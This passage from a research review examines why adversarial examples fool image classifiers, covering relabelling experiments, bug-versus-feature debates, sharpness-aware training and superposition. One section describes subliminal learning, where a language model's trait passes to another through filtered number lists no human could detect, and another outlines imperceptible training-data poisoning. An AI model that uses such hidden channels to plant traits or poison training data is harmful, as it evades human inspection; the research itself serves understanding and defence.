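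A further control replaced the ordinary network used for the attack with an adversarially trained one. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so the attack should add little useful signal. A new network trained on the resulting deterministic set scored 5.8% with the true labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones, so it had learned the false rule. The original version therefore succeeded because of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, and wrong labels and small pixel changes were not enough without them.

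These percentages do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on fragile features. The attack continues until the first network assigns the image to the target class with high confidence, which probably makes the fragile patterns stronger than they are in a normal photograph, so a network trained on normal photographs might give them less weight. The 63.3% is the accuracy a network can reach when it has very little besides fragile features to learn from.

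### Which architectures learn from the attacks

If fragile features belong to the data, separately trained networks should often learn the same ones. An attack that alters those features in an image to fool one network should then fool the others too, which would explain why attacks transfer. If this is right, the architectures that learn best from images altered to fool one network should also be the ones that such images fool most often.

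Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction with the deterministic set, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. They trained five architectures on this set and measured each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set. Separately, they trained a network of each architecture on normal data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled it. The architectures with higher test accuracy in the first experiment tended to be misled more often in the second. This was also true when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class.

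Five architectures are a small sample, and the experiment does not show why some are closer to ResNet-50 than others. The closer ones might share its design choices as well as its data. But the result fits the hypothesis and would be odd if transfer had nothing to do with learnable features. The hypothesis also gets some support from Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn from them.

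### Faint robust cues in the random set

The argument so far assumes that an attack within the limit leaves the robust features almost unrelated to the new label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small remaining relationship has a real effect. A small change cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the target class, and a network might learn from thousands of such shifts.

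Engstrom and colleagues explain the mechanism with a single feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can change f by only 0.1 cannot turn one into the other. Suppose each picture is given a random label and f is moved by 0.1 towards that label. Pictures labelled "cat" then have f = 1.1 if they show a cat and −0.9 if they show a dog, which averages 0.1. For pictures labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a linear classifier gives f a positive weight. Its predictions would match only half of the training labels, but it would be right every time on ordinary pictures, where f is 1 or −1.

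With deterministic labels, however, the same push leaves f strongly negatively correlated with the label. Every cat has the label "dog" and f = 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and f = −0.9. A classifier that relies on f therefore gets every ordinary picture wrong.

To see how much this matters in practice, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class outputs as features. Because these features are linear, he could calculate their robustness exactly. A new linear classifier trained on the random set using only these features classified 23.5% of the ordinary test images correctly. Training on the deterministic set instead gave 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

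Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the figure for restricted ImageNet. But his test used CIFAR-10, for which Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3%. Measured against 63.3%, robust cues would account for more than a third of the accuracy on the random set. That share should be a little lower, because guessing alone would give 10% and some of his features might not count as robust under the attack that built the set. They are robust to changes of 0.25, and the attack could use 0.5. But Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust cues than a linear model does. The control with the adversarially trained network also suggests a higher figure, since a network trained on the random set built from it reached 25.2% even though that set contains few useful fragile patterns.

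Engstrom and colleagues accept that robust cues leak into the random set and say this was one of their main reasons for building the deterministic one. Goh agrees that the deterministic result is more reliable and thinks it plausible that non-robust features produce most of its accuracy. The 43.7% from the deterministic set is better evidence than the 63.3% from the random set, because any robust cue the network learned from the deterministic set would have lowered its score.

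### Learning from other kinds of wrong label

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the attack was needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it got 63.1% of the test images right. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

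In a second experiment, Wallace trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then used it to label the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. When he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits, the figure rose to 94.5%.

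He calls all of this distillation, the standard term for training one model to imitate another. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about it, and a new network can learn from them some of what the first one learned. On this view, the experiments with attacked images are a special case of learning from a network's errors.

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two ways the new network might learn from the old one. It might recover the old network's weights, but that cannot explain their results, which also hold when the two networks have different architectures. Their own hypothesis is that the new network comes to use the same features. They suggest that a half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such errors learns the same association, and it scores above chance because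 many real frogs appear against green backgrounds. Copying the first network's features would not have helped if those features had been useless on new photographs.

They also argue that a large set of a network's outputs doesn't necessarily reveal how it works. A modest number of labelled points determines a linear classifier because it has so few parameters, but deep networks are much more flexible. Milli and colleagues, whom they cite, could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on images of random noise.

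This reply seems right about what distillation involves, but Wallace's experiments do narrow what the original ones can show. Success with wrong labels is evidence that the first network used some useful features, but those features need not be fragile. A person can see a green background, for example, and an attacker with a limit of 0.5 could not remove it. The conclusion that the features are non-robust rests on two details of the deterministic set that Wallace's unaltered errors lack. The attack could make only tiny changes, and the visible content taught a rule that fails on the test set.

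He also gives a two-dimensional example, in which he placed 32 points at random, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network classified it differently, and trained a second network on the moved points with the new classifications as labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the labels were random, no feature could have predicted them for new points, so the second network had recovered part of an arbitrary boundary. A network can therefore learn from adversarial examples without useful features in the sense of the definitions. But this test used the points that the first network had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had trained on. Recovering an arbitrary boundary would not help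 a network classify those photographs.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

In a comparable experiment on language models, the second model does seem to recover something private to the first. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters give a language model, the teacher, the standing instruction "You love owls". They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

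As with the relabelled photographs, a person inspecting the training data would find nothing to explain what the student learned. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Using 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, Feng and colleagues found that a student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time when it was trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA restricts training to a very simple change by freezing the model's weight matrices and adding to each one a low-rank correction, which can act in only a few directions.

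Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect exists only because of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student was trained with a standing instruction that named ChatGPT. Its answers contained "wolf" up to 97.9% of the time with that instruction in place, but about 1% of the time or less when the instruction named Qwen, the model's real name. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. When they chose the best step size for each rank separately, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank, not at intermediate ranks. Students whose weights could all change also acquired the preference when trained on enough number lists, up to a million for one animal.

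Whether teacher and student must begin as the same model matters for the comparison with images. Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer through numbers largely required this, and they gave a theoretical reason. If two networks have the same initial weights, under suitable conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own update, whatever the inputs are.

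Later experiments weaken the requirement, but the pattern remains. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, which come from different companies, on the same million number lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run. The gap may also reflect how Llama learns, since Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

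Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated the question more systematically, using small models whose training history they knew. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. In the Pythia family, 97% of students beat every control when they shared the teacher's base model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When the teacher and student had different architectures, Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. All of these counts were well above chance. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one.

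In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities covered animal names, and when the experimenters left the names out, the effect dropped sharply. It almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes. A similar leak affects experiments that use ordinary prose instead of numbers, where preferences pass between model families more easily. In one such data set, from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that words such as "grace" and "reverence" had passed the filters in about one row in two hundred. A person could in principle recognise these traces, like the robust cues that Goh found in the random set, and they explain some of the apparent transfer of meaningless patterns.

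Two studies suggest why the number lists work best within one model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed list of values, a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations. Training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. People can make sense of the vector's influence on animal questions, but its influence on numbers is a side effect of how that particular model is built. So a vector from another model, OLMo, made a biased Qwen model's numbers harder to predict, while Qwen's own vector made them easier to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this more directly by adding random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. The noise cannot contain any facts about animals or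 numbers, yet it made the transfer substantially stronger.

The fragile patterns in the deterministic set helped networks of other architectures classify new photographs correctly. The patterns could do this only because they correlate with the right labels in the photographs themselves, whereas nothing outside the models connects a particular list of numbers with cats.

Cloud and colleagues also built a small image version of their experiment. Feng and colleagues describe its network as having ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise, yet it also learns to classify digits. The extra outputs have meaning only in relation to the weights that teacher and student shared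 at the start. In Wallace's clothing experiment, by contrast, the new network started from its own random weights and still learned to read digits, because the labels it trained on were the names of digits.

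## Adversarial examples that come from the network rather than the data

The relabelling experiments showed that the standard attack alters patterns that also predict labels in ordinary photographs, but not that every adversarial example works this way. An attack might instead exploit a quirk of one trained network without changing the predictive patterns in the image. Crawford and colleagues call an image altered in this way an adversarial bug.

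Engstrom and colleagues contrast two worlds. In the bug world, a classifier gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the label in natural photographs, and an attacker can get either label by raising or lowering it. In the feature world, the attacker changes something that does predict the label. The success of the relabelling experiments rules out a pure bug world, because the new networks would have learned nothing about ordinary photographs from attacks that used only bugs.

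If every adversarial example were a bug in the network, a training method that removed the bugs could make networks robust without losing useful information, but if adversarial examples use predictive features, a robust network has to give up some of that information. Nakkiran argued that both kinds of adversarial example exist. This is possible because many different small changes to a photograph of a dog can make a network classify it as an airplane. Some of these changes may work on every network trained on the data and others on only one, and the method of attack determines which ones an attacker finds.

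### An attack that fools only one network

To find bugs, Nakkiran designed an attack that avoids the features networks share. Suppose that a picture shows a dog, the target is "airplane" and the network under attack is f. Ordinary PGD lowers f's loss for "airplane". This may turn the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and the extra blue could sway other networks too. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same data from different random starting weights. He then searched within the usual kind of limit for an image x′ that minimises

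L(f, x′, airplane) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, dog)

A change that misleads all eleven networks lowers the loss for f but raises the average loss for the other ten, so the search favours changes that mislead only f.

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran tested the altered images on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search, and counted an attack as transferring only if this network also predicted the target class.

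| Attack and limit | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 limit of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 limit of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

His attack almost always works on the network it was built for and almost never on another. Bugs are therefore common, since nearly every photograph has one within the limit on the size of the change. The ℓ2 limit is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used, but the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is standard.

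He then repeated the relabelling experiment with deterministic labels, shifting each label by one class so that every altered dog was labelled "frog". A network trained on images from ordinary PGD scored 23.7% on normal test photographs under the ℓ∞ limit and 33.2% under the ℓ2 limit. With images from his own attack, the scores were 2.5% and 2.8%. These networks had learned the shifted labels instead, and they scored 75.9% and 70.8% when he shifted the test labels in the same way.

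This result has a possible flaw. The attack rewards changes that keep the ten other networks confident in "dog", so it may strengthen faint dog patterns as well as avoid airplane patterns. A new network would then connect those dog patterns with the wrong label, which would lower its score further. Crawford and colleagues ran a version with random labels, which avoids this problem because no pattern of the original class predicts the new label. Their new network scored 11.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, whereas images from ordinary PGD gave 62.0%. The bugs evidently contain almost nothing that a network can use on other photographs.

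Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD also differ from the original ones. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the deterministic set followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible ones. Under the ℓ∞ limit, Nakkiran's network followed the visible patterns more often, with 40.4% accuracy on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. Under the ℓ2 limit, it followed the invisible patterns only slightly more often than the visible ones. Whether a network follows fragile patterns more than visible ones thus seems to depend on the set-up. Both of his replications still support the weaker claim that a network can learn from fragile patterns at all.

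### Fragility without fragile features

Nakkiran also constructed a data set in which only robust features predict the label, yet ordinary training produces a fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and starts as all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1). Random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction is then added to each value, and one image in ten has the wrong label.

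A classifier that checks whether the picture is mostly black or mostly white would still be correct if an attacker moved every pixel value by almost 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then change the network's answer for almost every test image by moving every pixel value by 0.01.

The network becomes fragile because it memorises the wrong labels. A white image labelled "black" differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its random speckle. To fit both, the network's output has to change from one label to the other over a very short distance, and this happens around roughly a thousand images. Nakkiran found that both kinds of noise are necessary. If every label is correct, the network can fit the data without these sharp changes. Without speckle, a mislabelled white image would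 be identical to a correctly labelled one, and no network could fit both. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Nakkiran rejects the formal definition of a non-robust feature, but claims that the squares contain none under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. The example proves that label noise and overfitting can cause fragility, but not that they are an important cause in CIFAR-10 networks, since real data sets don't consist of two nearly constant images. His attack on CIFAR-10 networks does find bugs in realistic networks, but it doesn't explain where they come from.

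### The claim that remains

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results and replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They noted that earlier theoretical work had derived adversarial examples from overfitting and from too little data. They argue that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the failed relabelling experiment supports the link they had drawn between transfer and learnable features.

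The reply is sound, but the original wording encouraged the misunderstanding. Ilyas and colleagues described vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", which reads like a complete explanation. A footnote in the current version allows for other causes and cites Nakkiran's attack. The narrower claim is enough to conclude that better-fitted networks will not become robust by themselves, but it does not establish how much each cause contributes to the fragility.

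Nakkiran also pointed out a danger specific to features. Suppose an attacker imperceptibly alters every training image, pushing each dog towards "frog", each frog towards "horse", and so on, but leaves the labels correct. A network trained on these images would learn to connect the faint frog patterns with the label "dog". Because the labels are symmetric, the 43.7% from the original relabelling experiment implies that the network would give the shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary test images, calling cats birds and dogs deer. The attacker could not do this with bugs, because they contain nothing that the new network would recognise in ordinary photographs.

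### How many attacks are bugs

Crawford and colleagues used their test with retrained copies of a network, described earlier, to measure the mix of bugs and features in ordinary attacks. They averaged the probabilities that four copies of the attacked network give to the ten classes. For an image x and its altered version x′, they then compared the two averages, p(x) and p(x′), using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. To put it on a meaningful scale, they divided it by the typical distance for two unaltered images from the classes concerned:

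JSΔ = JS( p(x), p(x′) ) / average JS between ordinary images of the two classes

If an image of a dog has been altered so that the attacked network classifies it as an airplane, a value of 1 means that the copies' predictions changed as much as they would between a real dog and a real airplane. A value near 0 means that their predictions hardly changed, which suggests a bug.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two ResNet-50s, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained adversarially at 8/255. The "bug share" is the percentage of successful attacks with a JSΔ below 0.10. A dash means that no figure was reported for that combination.

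| ℓ∞ limit | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Bug share, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Bug share, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

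Most successful attacks on the ordinary network look like bugs at the smallest limit, but hardly any do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, but that attacks which follow the gradient tend to use features once the limit is large enough. They suggest this happens because predictive features most strongly influence the loss during training.

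PGD finds almost no bugs at 8/255, but an attacker using another method could find them. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for almost every image at that limit. Removing the features that PGD uses would therefore leave many other ways to fool the network.

The adversarially trained network resists both kinds of attack much better at small limits. But more than a third of the attacks that succeed against it at 8/255 leave the copies' predictions almost unchanged, so adversarial training reduces bugs without eliminating them.

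A low JSΔ does not prove that an adversarial example is a bug. An image that fails at 1/255 was already close to the attacked network's boundary. A slight shift in a genuine feature could move it across that boundary without affecting the copies much, because their boundaries lie in slightly different places. This may be true of some of the 64.3%. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features, and they warn that the measure may not work for architectures or data sets on which training gives variable results.

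A separate test supports the distinction. During training, networks often see randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of each picture, which encourages them to use features that survive such edits. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random edits to images they had already attacked with a limit of 16/255. Of the images made with ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept their target label. Of those made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to their original class. Bugs therefore depend on a precise arrangement of pixels that a small rotation can destroy, whereas the patterns that PGD changes are about as stable as those in a natural photograph. The edits would not necessarily work as a defence, because the attacks were not designed to survive them.

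### Removing bugs but not features

Crawford and colleagues plotted the attacked network's loss for the target label around both kinds of example. Around a bug, the loss formed a narrow pit with steep sides. Around an image whose features PGD had changed, it was about as smooth as around a normal photograph.

This suggested that a training method that avoids sharp pits might remove bugs in particular. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. Where adversarial training perturbs the image, SAM perturbs the network's weights w, and it minimises

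E[ max L(w + e, x, y) ], with the maximum over all e shorter than a set length

A network trained with SAM has to keep its loss low even if its weights change slightly. With this training, the bug share at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, the bug share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

Earlier research had proposed that SAM makes networks more robust because it encourages them to learn robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest change that affects the features a network uses. They used the copies to choose the direction of the change, so that it had to act on what the networks share, and then checked whether it fooled the network being tested. The average ℓ2 length of this change was 0.38 for both ordinary and SAM-trained CIFAR-10 networks, but 1.61 for adversarially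 trained ones. SAM evidently makes bugs less common but leaves the features just as fragile.

This is some of the best evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses, because one intervention affects them so unequally. It also confirms Engstrom and colleagues' prediction that removing bugs would not be enough, since at 5/255 the network trained with SAM has a robust accuracy of 0.7%, the same as the ordinary network.

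### Fragile features in the robust data set

The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on their robust data set withstood about half of the attacks at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured robustness up to much larger limits. At a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network they used to build the data set had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, while a network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had 2.0%.

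The two results are compatible, because a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length about seven times the limit of 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues' accuracy had already fallen to 21.9% at a limit of 0.5. At 3/255, where the ℓ2 length is at most 0.65, Crawford and colleagues' network still scored 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. The data sets were also built with different networks, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against ℓ∞ attacks. Training on a robust data set therefore gives protection, but only against changes much smaller than the source network can withstand.

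Crawford and colleagues reject the explanation that the gap exists because robust features alone do not protect a network against bugs. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 had a JSΔ below 0.10, and most changed the copies' predictions too, which points to fragile features. As a further check, the researchers used the network trained on the robust data set to build another data set by the same method. The new images looked like the unrelated pictures from which the procedure had started, as in the non-robust data set. If the network had relied on the features people see, each image should have looked like the picture whose features it was meant to copy.

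They think the fragile features return because robust features are made out of fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reported evidence of this. A new network can learn the fragile components and use them directly, and nothing in the images forces it to combine them as the robust network did. But fragile patterns could also have survived the rebuilding of the images, and the experiments do not show which explanation is right. Either way, the finding weakens the original claim that one can effectively remove non-robust features from a data set.

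### Storing more features than there are dimensions

If a data set does not determine how a network computes its features, some of the fragility may come from how the network stores them. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, might help explain adversarial examples.

The idea assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction. Let h be the list of n numbers that a layer produces for some input. If feature i has the value aᵢ for this input and the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ, which gives

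vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

If all the directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But n dimensions allow only n perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than n features, some directions must overlap, and each active feature then slightly distorts the readings of others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time (the features are "sparse"). The network can also learn a threshold that suppresses weak readings.

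An attacker can make many small distortions add up, as in an attack on a linear classifier. Suppose that 100 features each overlap by 0.05 with the feature for "airplane", and that a normal photograph activates five of them with a strength of 1. The interference is then at most 0.25, and a threshold of 0.3 suppresses it. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, changing the airplane feature directly adds only 0.1 to its reading. But changing the other 100 as well, each in the direction that raises the airplane reading, adds a further 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which takes the reading well above the threshold.

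### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct all 100. These models store more features when the features are sparser, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the training data. They trained 30 models on features that were active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then changed each input by a tenth of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to make the reconstruction worse.

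Models that stored more features per hidden unit were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped, however, when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and Gorton and Lewis could not fully explain why. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features stored. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than one would expect from this number alone, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

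For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned features. With the same number of entries allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD increased the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks combine many small interferences.

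They could not test whether reducing superposition makes a real network more robust, because no known method directly changes superposition in one. Their ResNet18 results show only that adversarial training changes an indirect measure of superposition. They could think of no other reason for the autoencoders' lower error, but robust networks ignore much of the fine detail in an image, so their activations may vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap.

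Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each input lists separate pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass the input through m dimensions before it scores the classes. Because the rule is known exactly, they could check whether an attack that changed the network's answer had also changed the correct one.

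With as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The only way to change the network's answer was to change the correct one. With fewer dimensions than classes, the directions for different classes had to overlap, and attacks succeeded. For a linear network, the most effective ℓ2 attack from class s to class t is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₜ − wₛ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₜ and wₛ are the directions for the two classes. The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction lines up with this difference, even if the class has nothing to do with s or t. The changes that PGD found were very close to this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction).

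The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently when the pieces of evidence were independent of each other, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was strongly correlated across classes, the arrangements were almost the same and 98% transferred. An attack depends only on the angles between directions, so it works equally well on two networks whose arrangements differ by a rotation.

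Results on images are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict which other classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but the network's standard accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 under a weak penalty on large weights and 0.79 under a strong one, which made the network use fewer dimensions.

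In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the layer before the final scores has far more dimensions than there are classes, yet small adversarial perturbations reduce accuracy to zero. Overlap between the class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. Overlap between the many features in earlier layers could be, but the main experiments of Stevinson and colleagues concern only the final layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

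### Whether superposition is a rival explanation

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper presents superposition as an alternative to the feature account, and they take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause. Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement, which fits the evidence better because the two accounts mostly answer different questions. Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns in the data are useful for a network to learn, and superposition explains how the network stores them and why small changes to many of them can add up. Superposition can also produce either of the two worlds. Different networks share the same weaknesses if correlations in the data determine how features overlap, but if the arrangement is arbitrary, each network has its own weaknesses and the resulting attacks behave like bugs.

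The accounts disagree about whether fragility comes from the feature itself or from how the network stores it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, x₂ is fragile in any network because its whole signal is smaller than the attacker's limit, and more dimensions would not help. According to Stevinson and colleagues, however, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features its direction overlaps with. In their artificial task, a network with enough dimensions had none of this fragility and still kept all the information. If much of the fragility in real networks were caused by overlap, larger or better-organised networks could become more robust without giving up useful features.

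Their transfer results show that an attack can fool many networks because the networks store features in the same way, even if the features are not fragile. Crawford and colleagues would count such an attack as a use of data features, since their measure depends only on whether the copies' predictions change. The distinction between attacks that come from the data and attacks that come from the network is not perfectly sharp, because correlated evidence for one class also helps to predict related classes.

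The relabelling experiments are harder to explain by storage alone, because the new networks also classified unattacked photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that attacks work through interfering combinations of useful computations, and that a new network learns from these. If this is right, superposition explains how the attack reaches the useful patterns, but those patterns must still predict labels in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

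## What the features consist of and where they stop predicting

The relabelling experiments show that useful fragile patterns exist, but not what they look like. An attack reveals them only as a faint change that resembles noise. Researchers have since tried to describe what the patterns contain and to find out whether they still predict labels when the training method, kind of image or image quality changes.

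### Fine detail that people overlook

One candidate for these features is fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves vary rapidly and carry thin edges and textures. A high-pass filter keeps only the high frequencies, and a low-pass filter keeps only the low ones.

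Two commentators in the 2019 discussion of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues described an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers applied an extreme high-pass filter to the training and test images. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, although stretching the contrast makes the remaining detail visible. Networks trained on these pictures chose the right category about 50% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

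The experiment involved no attack and no false labels, so it is independent evidence that patterns people overlook can predict labels in photographs. Results from the opposite filter support the same conclusion. According to Communications of the ACM, when Haohan Wang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from images, the networks they tested performed worse.

Fine detail would also be easy to attack. The filtered pictures look grey because the detail changes each pixel's brightness only slightly, so an attacker limited to small changes can cancel or replace it, as with x₂ in the two-coordinate example. Goh found fine-detail patterns less useful than coarse ones, but those patterns were linear features, and a deep network can combine details in ways that a linear classifier cannot.

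The commentators also cited an experiment that added a single wave to every test image, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network made few errors with low-frequency waves but many with medium- and high-frequency ones. Adversarial training reduced errors at medium and high frequencies but increased them at low frequencies. It also reduced accuracy on foggy pictures, where the disturbance is mostly low-frequency, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

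They concluded that non-robust features are a special case of a familiar problem, which is that models fail on new kinds of data because they rely on superficial correlations. These are patterns that go with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. An adversarial example is the worst case of such a change in the data. On this view, adversarial training gives a network different superficial patterns to rely on, and researchers should test models on many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

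Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result and agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes a model should withstand. But they denied that their explanation was already the accepted one, because most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have. They added that their main concern was that people and models use different features, so any other kind of pattern that is useful to models but incomprehensible to people would support their case.

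The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how new the explanation was. However, the filtering experiment cannot fully justify the word "superficial", because a fine detail such as the texture of a dog's coat is not an accident of the data set.

### Fragments of recognisable things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes three types of feature by the patterns they respond to:

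- **Type A** features are robust and respond to things people recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the data set that are unrelated to anything people recognise in the picture.

An attacker who can change an image only slightly cannot redraw a dog, but might be able to alter the texture of its nose. The change would look like noise by itself, even though it affects a pattern that belongs to the dog. An imperceptible change can therefore still be related to the object.

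To test whether networks learn type B features, the researchers trained networks on relabelled attacked images, from which they learn mainly fragile features. They then tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, where only robust features should predict the label. If all the fragile features were type C, they would be useless on the rebuilt images, so a network trained with random labels should score no better than guessing, and one trained with deterministic labels should score worse.

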